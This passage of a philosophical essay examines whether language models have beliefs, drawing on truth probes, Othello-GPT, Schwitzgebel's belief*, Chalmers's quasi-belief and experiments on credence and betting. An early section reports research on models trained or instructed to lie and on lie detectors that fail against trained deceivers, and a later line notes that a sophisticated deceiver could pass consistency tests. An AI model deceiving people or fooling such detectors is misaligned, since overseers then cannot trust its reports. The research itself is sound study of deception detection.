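where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, n is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one, and c, g and k are fixed lists of numbers. True and false ordinary sentences then differ along g + k, while true and false negated sentences differ along g − k. A probe that has seen only ordinary sentences will tend to learn g + k. How well it separates the negated ones depends on

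(g + k)·(g − k) = |g|² − |k|².

If k is longer than g, this number is negative, and the probe will tend to call true negated sentences false. This would explain results below 50%. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can isolate g, which separates true from false in both. Bürger and colleagues used this finding to build a classifier that labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* report 93.8% accuracy across 52 realistic scenarios in which a model might lie.

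All these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much smaller and weaker than those of 2026. Researchers still use the methods. For example, *LUMOS* (2026) adapts Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring each possible answer and choosing the highest. But newer work has not settled whether the probes detect belief. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on transformed versions of familiar statements and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If so, those representations fall well short of coherence, since a belief about Paris shouldn't depend on how we phrase it.

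Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions. They propose a probe that can also label a statement as neither true nor false. This seems sensible, because a probe with only two labels will label even a sentence about a town somebody has just made up as true or false, and we would be wrong to report that label as the model's belief.

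*Did you lie?* ran a harder test, comparing 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed with models that had only been instructed to lie. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying came from an instruction, but every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse when it came from training. Training may have changed how the models represent truth, or the detectors may have been picking up the instruction to lie. In either case, the high accuracies reported in 2024 don't carry over to the models we would most want to check.

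### From representations to beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein consider a wider range of evidence than truth probes. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. To rule out the possibility that the activations contained only the list of moves and the probes had computed the position from it, the researchers edited the activations for particular squares. The network then predicted moves that fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to it. It also played as well in a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had left out of its training.

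Some later, less favourable evidence suggests that Othello-GPT gets from the board to its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Such rules may not meet Fodor's second condition, which requires reasoning of a familiar kind. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such representations exist but are very complex and depend heavily on context.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs. In their view, beliefs must also work with desires to guide action, and slight changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. If its representations don't guide it steadily, they may not play the role of beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable aim, such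 as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. The second reply implies that the model has beliefs but often lies about them, so we would need independent evidence of what it believed before accepting that reply.

Agents that write and test software over many steps have strengthened the case for belief since the early experiments, because it is natural to explain their actions by their beliefs about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, partly because these agents take their goals from the user and begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. Some systems now remember earlier sessions, and the lack of such memory was never a very strong reason to deny beliefs within a session, since a person who forgets everything overnight can still believe during the afternoon that it is raining.

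They also admit that they have no full answer to whether models tag sentences as true or false. Another gap concerns beliefs that nobody is currently thinking about. Most adults, for example, believe they have heads even while asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model would store such beliefs in its weights, while its activations would correspond to what it is currently thinking. A truth probe reads only activations, and only after someone has given the model a sentence. It can therefore show that the model marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true on reading it, but we need a further argument to say that the model believed it all along.

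David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious project, propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. One of its central challenges is "thought logging", which means building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. For a travel assistant, the log might first record a belief, with a credence of 0.9, that the user wants to go to Paris, and a little later an intention to compare train fares.

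Present tools are a long way from producing such a log. A truth probe can only be applied to sentences the researcher supplies, so it can't identify which of countless propositions the model is now considering. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features without labels. Researchers have used them to find features for particular people and places, errors in code and deceptive behaviour, but having a feature for Paris falls short of having a belief about it. The most promising tool may be the activation oracle, a language model that researchers train to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. An oracle could fill in the log, but we would need something like Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to check whether its answers described the first model's attitudes or were merely plausible.

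### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. A lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent. She draws conclusions from this, keeps her other claims consistent with it and lets it guide what she says in court, but at home she may think he probably did it.

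A person's beliefs normally stay the same from one situation to the next and change with the evidence, while what she accepts can also change with what is at stake. We have to watch her in different situations to tell the two apart. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance, since accepted claims can also affect output, occur across many subjects and fit together fairly well. For example, a model helping with a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France might mark that claim as true for the whole conversation. We could not tell from a probe trained on simple facts whether the model had come to believe the claim or was only accepting it for the story.

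Friedman and Duede also worry that what a probe finds depends on the concepts that researchers bring to it. For instance, researchers who probed Othello networks got very different results when they asked whether a square was "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Friedman and Duede find it strange, too, that a model might have a second truth direction that it hardly uses, since nothing in our mental lives seems to match it. This worry is weaker, because nobody knows how brains encode truth, and a representationalist doesn't have to assume that machines do it in the same way.

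Their remedy is to study behaviour first. They cite an argument from neuroscience that nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Biologists first had to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings, and could then ask what the feathers contribute. They think researchers should likewise watch what models do as the prompts, tools, conversation length and training vary, and only then look for mechanisms. A later section describes a test, roughly of this kind, of whether a single degree of belief predicts what a model does across several tasks.

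*Did you lie?* gives their view some indirect support. Testing a lie detector required models that believed the opposite of what they said, and the paper judges that most existing examples didn't qualify. Its evidence about what its own models believed came partly from the reasoning they wrote out. So even in research on detectors that read activations, what a model says and does helps determine what counts as a correct reading.

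Behaviour alone won't settle the matter either. According to Friedl and colleagues, a model that reports its beliefs and one that says what its evaluators would accept can behave identically throughout training. Researchers could combine the two methods by following a candidate state through conversations that vary the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed, and then the reverse. A state that changed only with the evidence would look like a belief. Friedman and Duede don't rule out such experiments, but they think designing suitable data would take a research project of its own.

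### If nobody finds one

Suppose researchers do find a state that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true in any wording and any conversation. Suppose also that this state changes only in response to evidence, and that it guides the model when it answers questions and books flights. A representationalist would then have excellent reason to assert the realist's formula. Many interpretationists and dispositionalists would also welcome the discovery, because it would explain the behaviour that had already led them to credit the model with the belief. But someone who thinks a believer must be able to feel surprise would still say that the model believes nothing.

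If the search fails, the first thing to ask is whether researchers looked in the right way. Most probes look for one or two directions in a single layer. A model that stored its geography in something like a map, or spread it over many layers, might have inner representations that these probes would miss. But suppose that better tools also find nothing, and we become convinced that there is no such state. The argument against the model's belief would then run:

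1. If the model believes that Paris is the capital of France, it has an inner state with that content which plays the right causal role.
2. The model has no such state.
3. So the model does not believe that Paris is the capital of France.

The argument is valid, and research on networks could establish the second premise. The first premise is representationalism, which Herrmann and Levinstein don't rely on, since they accept that on many accounts belief requires no inner representation. If the search failed, they would conclude only that it was less helpful to describe models as having beliefs. A dispositionalist who credits the alien Rudolfo with beliefs, whatever doctors find inside him, rejects the first premise. No experiment on a network could show that she is wrong, because the premise is about what believing is.

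## A nursing robot, and belief-words that leave the metaphysics open

People often need to describe a machine before anyone has settled what believing is. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot nurse's assistant that keeps a client's pills in a certain drawer. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer where it left them yesterday, doesn't find them, and asks whether somebody has moved them. Then it starts a search or calls for help.

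Psychologists give young children a similar puzzle, the false-belief task. In a common version, a child sees a toy moved while its owner is out of the room, and has to say where the owner will look for it. To predict the robot's path, we have to track where it last left the pills, not where they are now. We would naturally say that the robot believes the pills are still in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects such talk to become practically unavoidable once robots share our rooms and pavements. He also thinks a slightly different word would let us talk this way without deciding whether the robot really believes anything.

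### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel is a superficialist about belief. He holds that what someone believes depends entirely on readily observed facts, not on the deep workings of the brain or mind. A strict behaviourist counts only facts about what someone does and would do. On that view, a figure of solid balsa wood would have a person's beliefs if it always acted and reacted as that person does.

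Schwitzgebel includes more than this in the surface pattern that makes up a belief. He counts dispositions to act, to reason and to have conscious experiences. A human nurse who believes that the pills are in the drawer will go there to fetch them, will conclude that they are in the client's room, and will feel surprised if the drawer is empty. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is just having a certain pattern of acting, thinking and feeling.

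His intuitive defence is that our judgments about imagined cases follow the dispositions. We credit an alien like Rudolfo with beliefs whatever his insides are like. But we wouldn't say that a being believed the pills were in the drawer if it had no tendency to look there, mention the drawer, or expect to find anything there, even if its insides were as close to ours as possible. This second case is less of a problem for representationalists than the first, because they also require the inner state to play the right causal role.

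The pragmatic defence starts from why we care what people believe. Suppose some people had our dispositions but very different insides, and we said that they "schmelieve" things rather than believe them. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone buying them birthday presents would want a third word, say "lululieve", for what they have in common. We would also use that word for new acquaintances, since we know nothing about their insides. Schwitzgebel concludes that lululieving is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believing" all along. His argument makes a good case that we should have meant this, but it is weaker evidence that we did, because he suspects that the ordinary concept contains conflicting strands.

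Some critics call superficialism unscientific because it ignores the mechanisms behind belief. Schwitzgebel answers that a theory built on those mechanisms would be a theory of human or mammalian belief. If we want to ask whether aliens or machines have beliefs, we shouldn't rule them out just because they work differently inside.

### Why the robot gets an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that when we ask what someone believes, we care about her conscious experience as well as her behaviour. For example, we want to know what a friend silently thinks of our new partner, as well as what she will say. If someone behaved exactly as if she believed something, but her only relevant experience was the sound of a trumpet, we would hesitate to say she believed it. So while behaviourists could say that a sophisticated enough robot simply believes the pills are in the drawer, Schwitzgebel thinks a being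 with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, which matches part of the pattern and departs sharply from the rest.

Much depends on this condition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow dispositionalism, which leaves experience out, from wide dispositionalism, which includes it. It concludes that on every viable narrow theory, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires. It also finds it conceivable that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it, which suggests that desire, at least, doesn't require feeling. Similarly, a nurse who found the drawer empty and calmly opened the next one may have felt no surprise, but we would still say she had believed the pills were in the first. Schwitzgebel can accept this example because he requires a good overall match to the pattern, not a match in every part. It is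 harder to say how much of the experience could be missing before there was no longer a belief.

Nor can we just check whether the robot is conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks that most scientists and most of the public regard present AI systems as not meaningfully conscious, but that this agreement may soon break down. He expects a long dispute to follow, because every test for consciousness rests on assumptions that somebody can reasonably reject. Meanwhile, people will still want to say where the robot thinks the pills are. So he introduces belief*, which requires the behavioural dispositions of a believer, and those cognitive ones that we can define in terms of behaviour, but no experience. A language model believes* that p if, roughly:

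1. It consistently gives p, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about p directly.
2. It often brings in p when p bears on something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies p, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from p and its other beliefs*.
4. When p and its other beliefs* plainly imply q, and q matters to what it is about to write, it usually writes q or enters a state that makes it easier to write q later.
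5. All this stays fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against p.

The belief that Paris is the capital of France is easy to attribute to language models. They give the right answer, use it when planning trips, and stick to it when challenged. When a user told GPT-4 that the capital was Nice, it contradicted him. It could also suggest other destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

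A harder question is which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answer is cobalt. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 11 March 2025, it first said iron. It then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, but still called it iron. Finally, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and answered cobalt. On other occasions it gave a right or wrong answer without wavering. It therefore failed the first condition, and also the fourth, because it was still writing "iron" when its own arithmetic pointed to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 kept switching its answer on whether waffles are better than eggs. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these examples show how the conditions work but tell us little about current systems.

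The conditions are deliberately vague. Schwitzgebel says an ascription of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand, and a hospital would presumably demand more consistency than a quiz team. Two of the conditions also refer to the model's other beliefs*, so we can't check one belief* entirely by itself. We have to ascribe a whole set and see how well it fits, much as an interpretationist would.

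In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko sets a stricter standard, although he too thinks no hidden essence makes something a belief. He wants superficialists to be able to say that some systems only seem to believe things. His example is a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, which answers questions and pursues preset aims but has no motivations or plans of its own. He thinks its web of dispositions may be too thin for belief.

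It makes sense to want a thick web, because what people do with a belief depends on what else they want. Someone who believes the sea is cold may stay out of it, or may jump in because she likes cold water. A robot with a single aim would show its belief about the drawer in very few ways. But this is a reason to require many aims, not to require that they be the robot's own, since a nurse who spent her whole shift following orders would still believe the pills were in the drawer.

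### Quasi-belief

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the models we talk to are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, so he takes no position on whether models have beliefs. Interpretationists will say that every quasi-belief is a belief, while someone who thinks that belief requires experience can accept that the robot has a quasi-belief without accepting that it has a belief. The two sides will still expect the robot to roll to the same drawer.

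Quasi-beliefs can still explain some of the behaviour that beliefs would explain. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, we should expect it to give that solution. Simple systems can have quasi-beliefs too. Chalmers allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the flat it cleans.

Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough for us to interpret a model, in reply to the objection that models are too inconsistent to interpret at all. A model can have quasi-beliefs about many subjects and lack them where its answers keep changing. Schwitzgebel says something similar about Paris and manganese.

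One critic objects that if we tell a model to play a villain, its apparent beliefs may all reverse at once. But an actor's lines also change with the part, and we might predict the model better by supposing that it quasi-believes someone has asked it to play a role. To test this, we could ask it to drop the role and see whether its earlier answers return. If its answers instead followed whatever part it had last played, we should stop ascribing stable quasi-beliefs to it.

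### Does a neutral word avoid commitment?

Someone who says that the robot quasi-believes the pills are in the drawer is still committed to saying that the robot exists and behaves as if it believed this. If it rolled to a different drawer each time, she would have to withdraw the claim. This commitment is thin, and she leaves open only whether meeting it is enough for belief.

For many purposes, she may never have to return to that question. A programmer may want to know whether a model believes it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, because the two need different library calls. If a colleague objects that models don't believe anything, the programmer can ask instead whether the model quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, and they can keep working.

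The question matters again when we want to draw conclusions that the behaviour alone doesn't support. Suppose the robot has seen that the drawer is empty but tells the client that the pills are in it. Schwitzgebel is willing to write "say*" and "tell*" as well as "believe*", so he could presumably say that the robot lied*. The client still wouldn't know whether to blame the robot or its manufacturer.

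Or we may want to know why the robot went to the drawer. "Because it quasi-believed the pills were there" fits the trip into a pattern of behaviour but doesn't explain what produced it. Chalmers wants to know that too, so in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he proposes thought logging, he looks to mechanisms as well as behaviour.

The word can also stop being neutral. "The model has only quasi-beliefs" sounds like a denial that it has real ones. In an online discussion of the term, one participant pointed out that anyone who uses it to answer the question of whether a model has real beliefs, rather than to set that question aside, needs an argument.

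### If the asterisk wears off

Schwitzgebel doubts that people will keep the asterisk, which is hard to pronounce. He expects them to say that robots "believe" things, loosely at first, until that seems to be the word's literal meaning. Anyone who still asked whether the robot *really* believed something would then seem to be quibbling.

Alan Turing made a similar prediction in 1950. He thought that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. These are separate changes, because people may revise their opinion after learning something about machines but may adopt a new use of a word merely because it is convenient. For example, we say that a ship with diesel engines sails on Tuesday, even though we know it has no sails.

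Schwitzgebel predicts that the word "belief" will shift its meaning, and says that in our present language such robots would be at best in-between believers. If he is right, someone who says in twenty years that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer won't be contradicting someone who denies it today.

Schwitzgebel's argument about schmelief, however, seems to favour dropping the asterisk. The human nurse believes that the pills are in the drawer, and the robot believes* it. A ward manager who wants to know which drawer each will go to needs a word for what they share. By the reasoning about Trina and Jordan, that word would be more useful, and perhaps that is how we should have used "believe" all along. Dropping the asterisk would then correct our language, not just loosen it. Schwitzgebel can reply that Trina and Jordan share everything we care about, including their experiences,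 while the nurse and the robot may not. This reply is convincing when we are talking about friends but less so for a machine that fetches pills, and he grants that we often care more about behaviour than about inner life.

If the word's meaning changes, people may still draw the old conclusions from it. A daughter who hears that the robot knows when her mother takes her pills may assume that it would also notice if her mother were frightened. Posłajko thinks we should therefore ask whether extending the word to robots would serve our social and moral aims, and not only whether we can extend it. Schwitzgebel expects people to still care whether robots are conscious and to need other words to discuss it.

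### What the neutral words can hide

Some critics of quasi-belief worry more about prediction. One argued in the same online discussion that "quasi-" makes a model's beliefs sound like a weaker version of ours, when they may closely resemble ours in one context and break down bizarrely in another. This critic suggested using a different label for each context and tracking which of the usual inferences hold there. That seems too cautious, since a label that applies to only one context can't help us predict behavior in another. But researchers can test whether dispositions that occur together in people also occur together in models.

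Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran such a test. They asked eight versions of four small models to choose between, for example, two drugs, each with a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to pick the drug that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. From its choices on 400 problems, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute, using the formula

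ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f,

where p is the probability that it chooses drug A, d_f is A's lead over B on attribute f (from −2 to 2), and β_f is the weight of that attribute. Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 0.8 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. If A leads by two levels on efficacy and one on safety, but trails by two on adherence, the sum is 1.6 + 1 − 1 = 1.6, so the model should choose A about 83% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, even though safety has the larger weight.

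On new problems about drugs, public policy and software, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute that a model named had the largest contribution only 61% of the time, ranging from 37% for one model choosing software to 85% for another choosing policies. The models still did better than random naming, which would have given about 25%, and they almost never named the symmetry of a drug's packaging when it was one of the four attributes.

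Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", a set of priorities that guides the model's choices but that the model can only partly report. Their formula only reconstructs those priorities, and a mismatch between it and the model's report means little when two attributes contribute almost equally. People misreport their reasons too. Still, someone who hears only that a model quasi-believes safety matters most can't tell whether to expect it to choose the safer drug or just to say "safety".

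Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case, as he does when a person sincerely says that all races are equal but doesn't behave accordingly. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) think that calling the person's case in-between leaves her behaviour unexplained. Like some other realists, they allow that someone can hold contradictory beliefs in separate parts of the mind, so her speech can draw on one belief and her unreflective behaviour on the other. They accept that everyday belief ascription may be superficial, but deny that belief itself is. They cite experiments that they think only inner representations can explain.

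In one experiment, people sorting playing cards were faster and made fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the structure of people's beliefs about the task, since the second belief contains negations that the mind has to process. In another experiment, from 1959, people did a very dull task and then agreed to tell others that it was fun. Those paid one dollar later rated the task more highly than those paid twenty. Twenty dollars was a good excuse for lying, while those paid one dollar apparently protected their good opinion of themselves by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

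These findings are good evidence about human beings, but it is less clear that they show what belief is in general. A robot that found the drawer empty and updated its records without any urge to excuse its mistake would differ from us psychologically, but that seems a poor reason to deny that it had believed the pills were there. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture" and mistakes a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing.

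Architecture can still matter for prediction. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish stored beliefs from conclusions we can work out when we need them. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets will usually confirm this faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127. Two nursing robots might differ in a similar way. One stores the pills' location, and the other works it out each time from a log of its last visit. Both believe* that the pills are in the drawer, and both will roll there today. If a technician clears the log overnight, only the first will go straight there tomorrow.

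## Sixteen answers predicted from one degree of belief

If a nurse believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, we can predict that she will say the disease is likely, order a test, and accept a bet on the result if the odds are good. Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether we can predict language models the same way. They asked each model sixteen questions about the same case, inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others.

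### The questions

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the models read profiles of real patients from an American health survey and judged whether each one had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific cases, they read about survey experiments and judged whether one group of participants would score higher on average than another. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to two versions of GPT-5.6.

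Three of the sixteen questions asked how likely something was, for example that the patient was ill. The model answered one with a number, one with a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by picking from five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model decide how likely the disease had to be to justify screening. Four required screening if the probability was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. The remaining eight expressed the same four thresholds through the payoffs of a bet or through how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

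Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. If z is the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, the expected gain is

2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1,

which is positive when z is above 1/3. A model that wants to win points should therefore accept this bet about exactly those patients it would screen under the 33.3% rule. It should also screen the same patients if we tell it that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one.

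### From a hidden number to an action

Nobody can observe z directly, and inferring it from the answers could make the test too easy, because a single number can record any set of answers. If a model answered yes, no, yes and yes, we could write its answers as the digits of 0.1011, but a higher number wouldn't mean a stronger belief in anything. Smolin and Wilder therefore restrict how z can relate to the answers. The probability the model states must equal z on average, and the chance of a "yes" must rise as z rises.

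For decisions with a stated or implied threshold τ, their most general formula is

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ],

where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)). The number α measures a general leaning towards acting, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between z and τ. Take α = 0, β = 3, z = 0.5 and τ = 1/3. Then logit z is 0 and logit τ is ln(1/2), or −ln 2, so

logit Pr(act) = 3 × ln 2 = ln 8.

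The odds of acting are 8 to 1, so the probability is 8/9. If z were 0.2, it would be 1/9, and if z were 1/3, it would be 1/2. With a much larger β, the model would almost always act when z was above the threshold and almost never when it was below. The formula allows for some noise, which seems right, since people don't always choose the same way in the same situation either.

Smolin and Wilder also tried looser rules, one with a more flexible relation between z and the answers and one with a second hidden number. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

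### How well the predictions worked

In the main test, they learned a separate α and β for each decision from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. The capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones scored far lower. The weaker models' chance of acting rose only gradually with z, while the strongest models nearly always acted when z was above a certain point and rarely acted when it was below.

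For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It may be a good measure of a model's credence because it predicted what models did when they weren't asked for a percentage, even if a single statement cannot directly reveal a credence, as Keeling and Street argued.

Weaker models were sensitive to wording, often needing a higher z to recommend a bet than to act under an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, which isn't necessarily irrational. Under each wording, these models still became more likely to bet or act as z rose, so they may treat some patients as more likely to be ill than others without applying one consistent probability. Wording had hardly any effect on the strongest models.

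The hardest test was predicting decisions in a new setting. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two subjects and applied it to the third, did the same with the three ways of expressing a threshold, or did both at once. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. So an observer who had studied a strong model's decisions only about patients and werewolves could infer z from some of its answers about a survey experiment and predict how it would bet on the result. She could not do this just by memorising how the model tended to answer each question.

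All these cases were one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, and Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether belief predicts behaviour equally well in other tasks. They also kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all sixteen questions. This excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so its behaviour may be less orderly than its scores suggest.

### Models that bet against themselves

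In several other studies, models look much less consistent. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely certain future events were, then told them to bet on those events in line with their beliefs, at odds from Metaculus, a forecasting site. No model chose the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often chose it less than half the time. Most of the models could work out which way to bet on a fair coin, so the task itself was not too hard for them.

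The models saw the market's odds only when they had to bet, and those odds are evidence about the event. But a model that moved its estimate towards the market's should have bet less, not switched sides.

Pal and colleagues found milder inconsistency in two other tests. In one, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them that their answer was wrong. The models generally searched more and gave way to the user more often when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate. A model's calibration also poorly predicted whether it acted on its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models gave informative confidence scores but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was so high that they should have abstained.

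Bets were more revealing in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a small pilot study in which models bet an invented currency on their forecasts about other models' answers. Their forecasts were right about 99% of the time when they staked at least 40,000 coins, and about 74% of the time when they staked fewer than 1,000.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that stated probabilities must meet if they are the beliefs an agent acts on. First, the agent's choices must shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. Second, the probability must reflect all the information about the outcome that influences the agent's choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 18 of the other 80,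 the model's decisions reflected information that its 30% estimate left out.

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks. In all sixteen combinations, the model's decision contained information about the illness that its stated probability left out, though not much for the strongest models. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and by about 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. The choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly did not in only one. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on z and also found only small violations for capable models.

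Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify" the report, and point out that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass too.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pal and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models were inconsistent. The two studies also count different things as failures. A model that always held out for unusually good odds would bet too little by Pal and colleagues' standard, but Smolin and Wilder could learn its threshold and predict its bets well. Betting on the wrong side is a more serious problem. If a model states a high probability for an event but bets against it, its bets are a good reason to withdraw any claim, based on that stated probability, that it believes the event is likely.

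### Degrees of belief that do not fit together

A model can act consistently on its degree of belief in one proposition even if its beliefs in different propositions don't fit together. Suppose it puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 20%, and a certain symptom at three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' theorem, learning that the patient has the symptom should multiply the odds of disease by three, from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the model's answer is 60% instead, its answers are incoherent.

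Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways a model can take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often gave better results than the exact calculation, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world was inaccurate. In the example, 60% would be correct if the symptom were really six times as common in people with the disease. An interpretationist might then say that the model's update was better evidence of what it believed about the symptom than its explicit statement.

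*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models updated more coherently. But according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without first reasoning could not do accurate Bayesian inference, even in a simple setting. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its probabilities at first drifted, although it had learned nothing new.

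None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder, who infer a degree of belief in one proposition at a time and don't ask whether it is consistent with degrees of belief in other propositions. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their tests of action did not necessarily do well on a test of probabilistic coherence. They think an agent can really hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

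### Which thing has the belief?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* also reports that stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent within a single conversation but often clashed across separate ones. This may be because a model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, so it can make the later ones fit. Or the clashing answers may have come from different believers. In the formula B(m, p), m has stood for "the model", which could mean several things. Anyone who accepts the formula is committed to the existence of a believer, so we need to ask which of these things the believer is.

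The simplest candidate is the trained network, which has the same weights in every conversation. It seems to be what we mean when we say GPT-5.6 believes that Paris is the capital of France. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, Chalmers rejects this candidate because a model in this sense is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one conversation to another to fit a single description. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who approach the question as interpretationists, agree that we can't predict a model's behaviour across all its conversations from one set of beliefs and desires. If one user convinces a chatbot that a recent election went one way and another user convinces it of the opposite, no single belief about the election will predict what it tells both of them next.

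A computer in a data centre is no better, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas. Each machine also handles many conversations at once.

Chalmers concludes that we are talking to a thread, a series of computations in which each inherits the conversation's history from the one before. He compares this link to memory (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). He also compares the case to the television series *Severance*, in which the same body has one personality at work and another at home. He is inclined to think that psychological connections matter more to identity than physical ones, for people as well as machines. On his account, two conversations with the same model involve two quasi-believers, each of which begins with its own conversation.

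A thread can continue even if the company switches to a different model halfway through, but Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch probably brings in a new mind. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it reuses for later tokens. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, which ended in that word. If another model took over after the first two words of that line, it would receive the text but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, their term for one model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

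Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even that long. He argues that hardly anything except the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next, and that the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. The stored plan is good evidence against the first claim, since it affects the line without appearing in the transcript.

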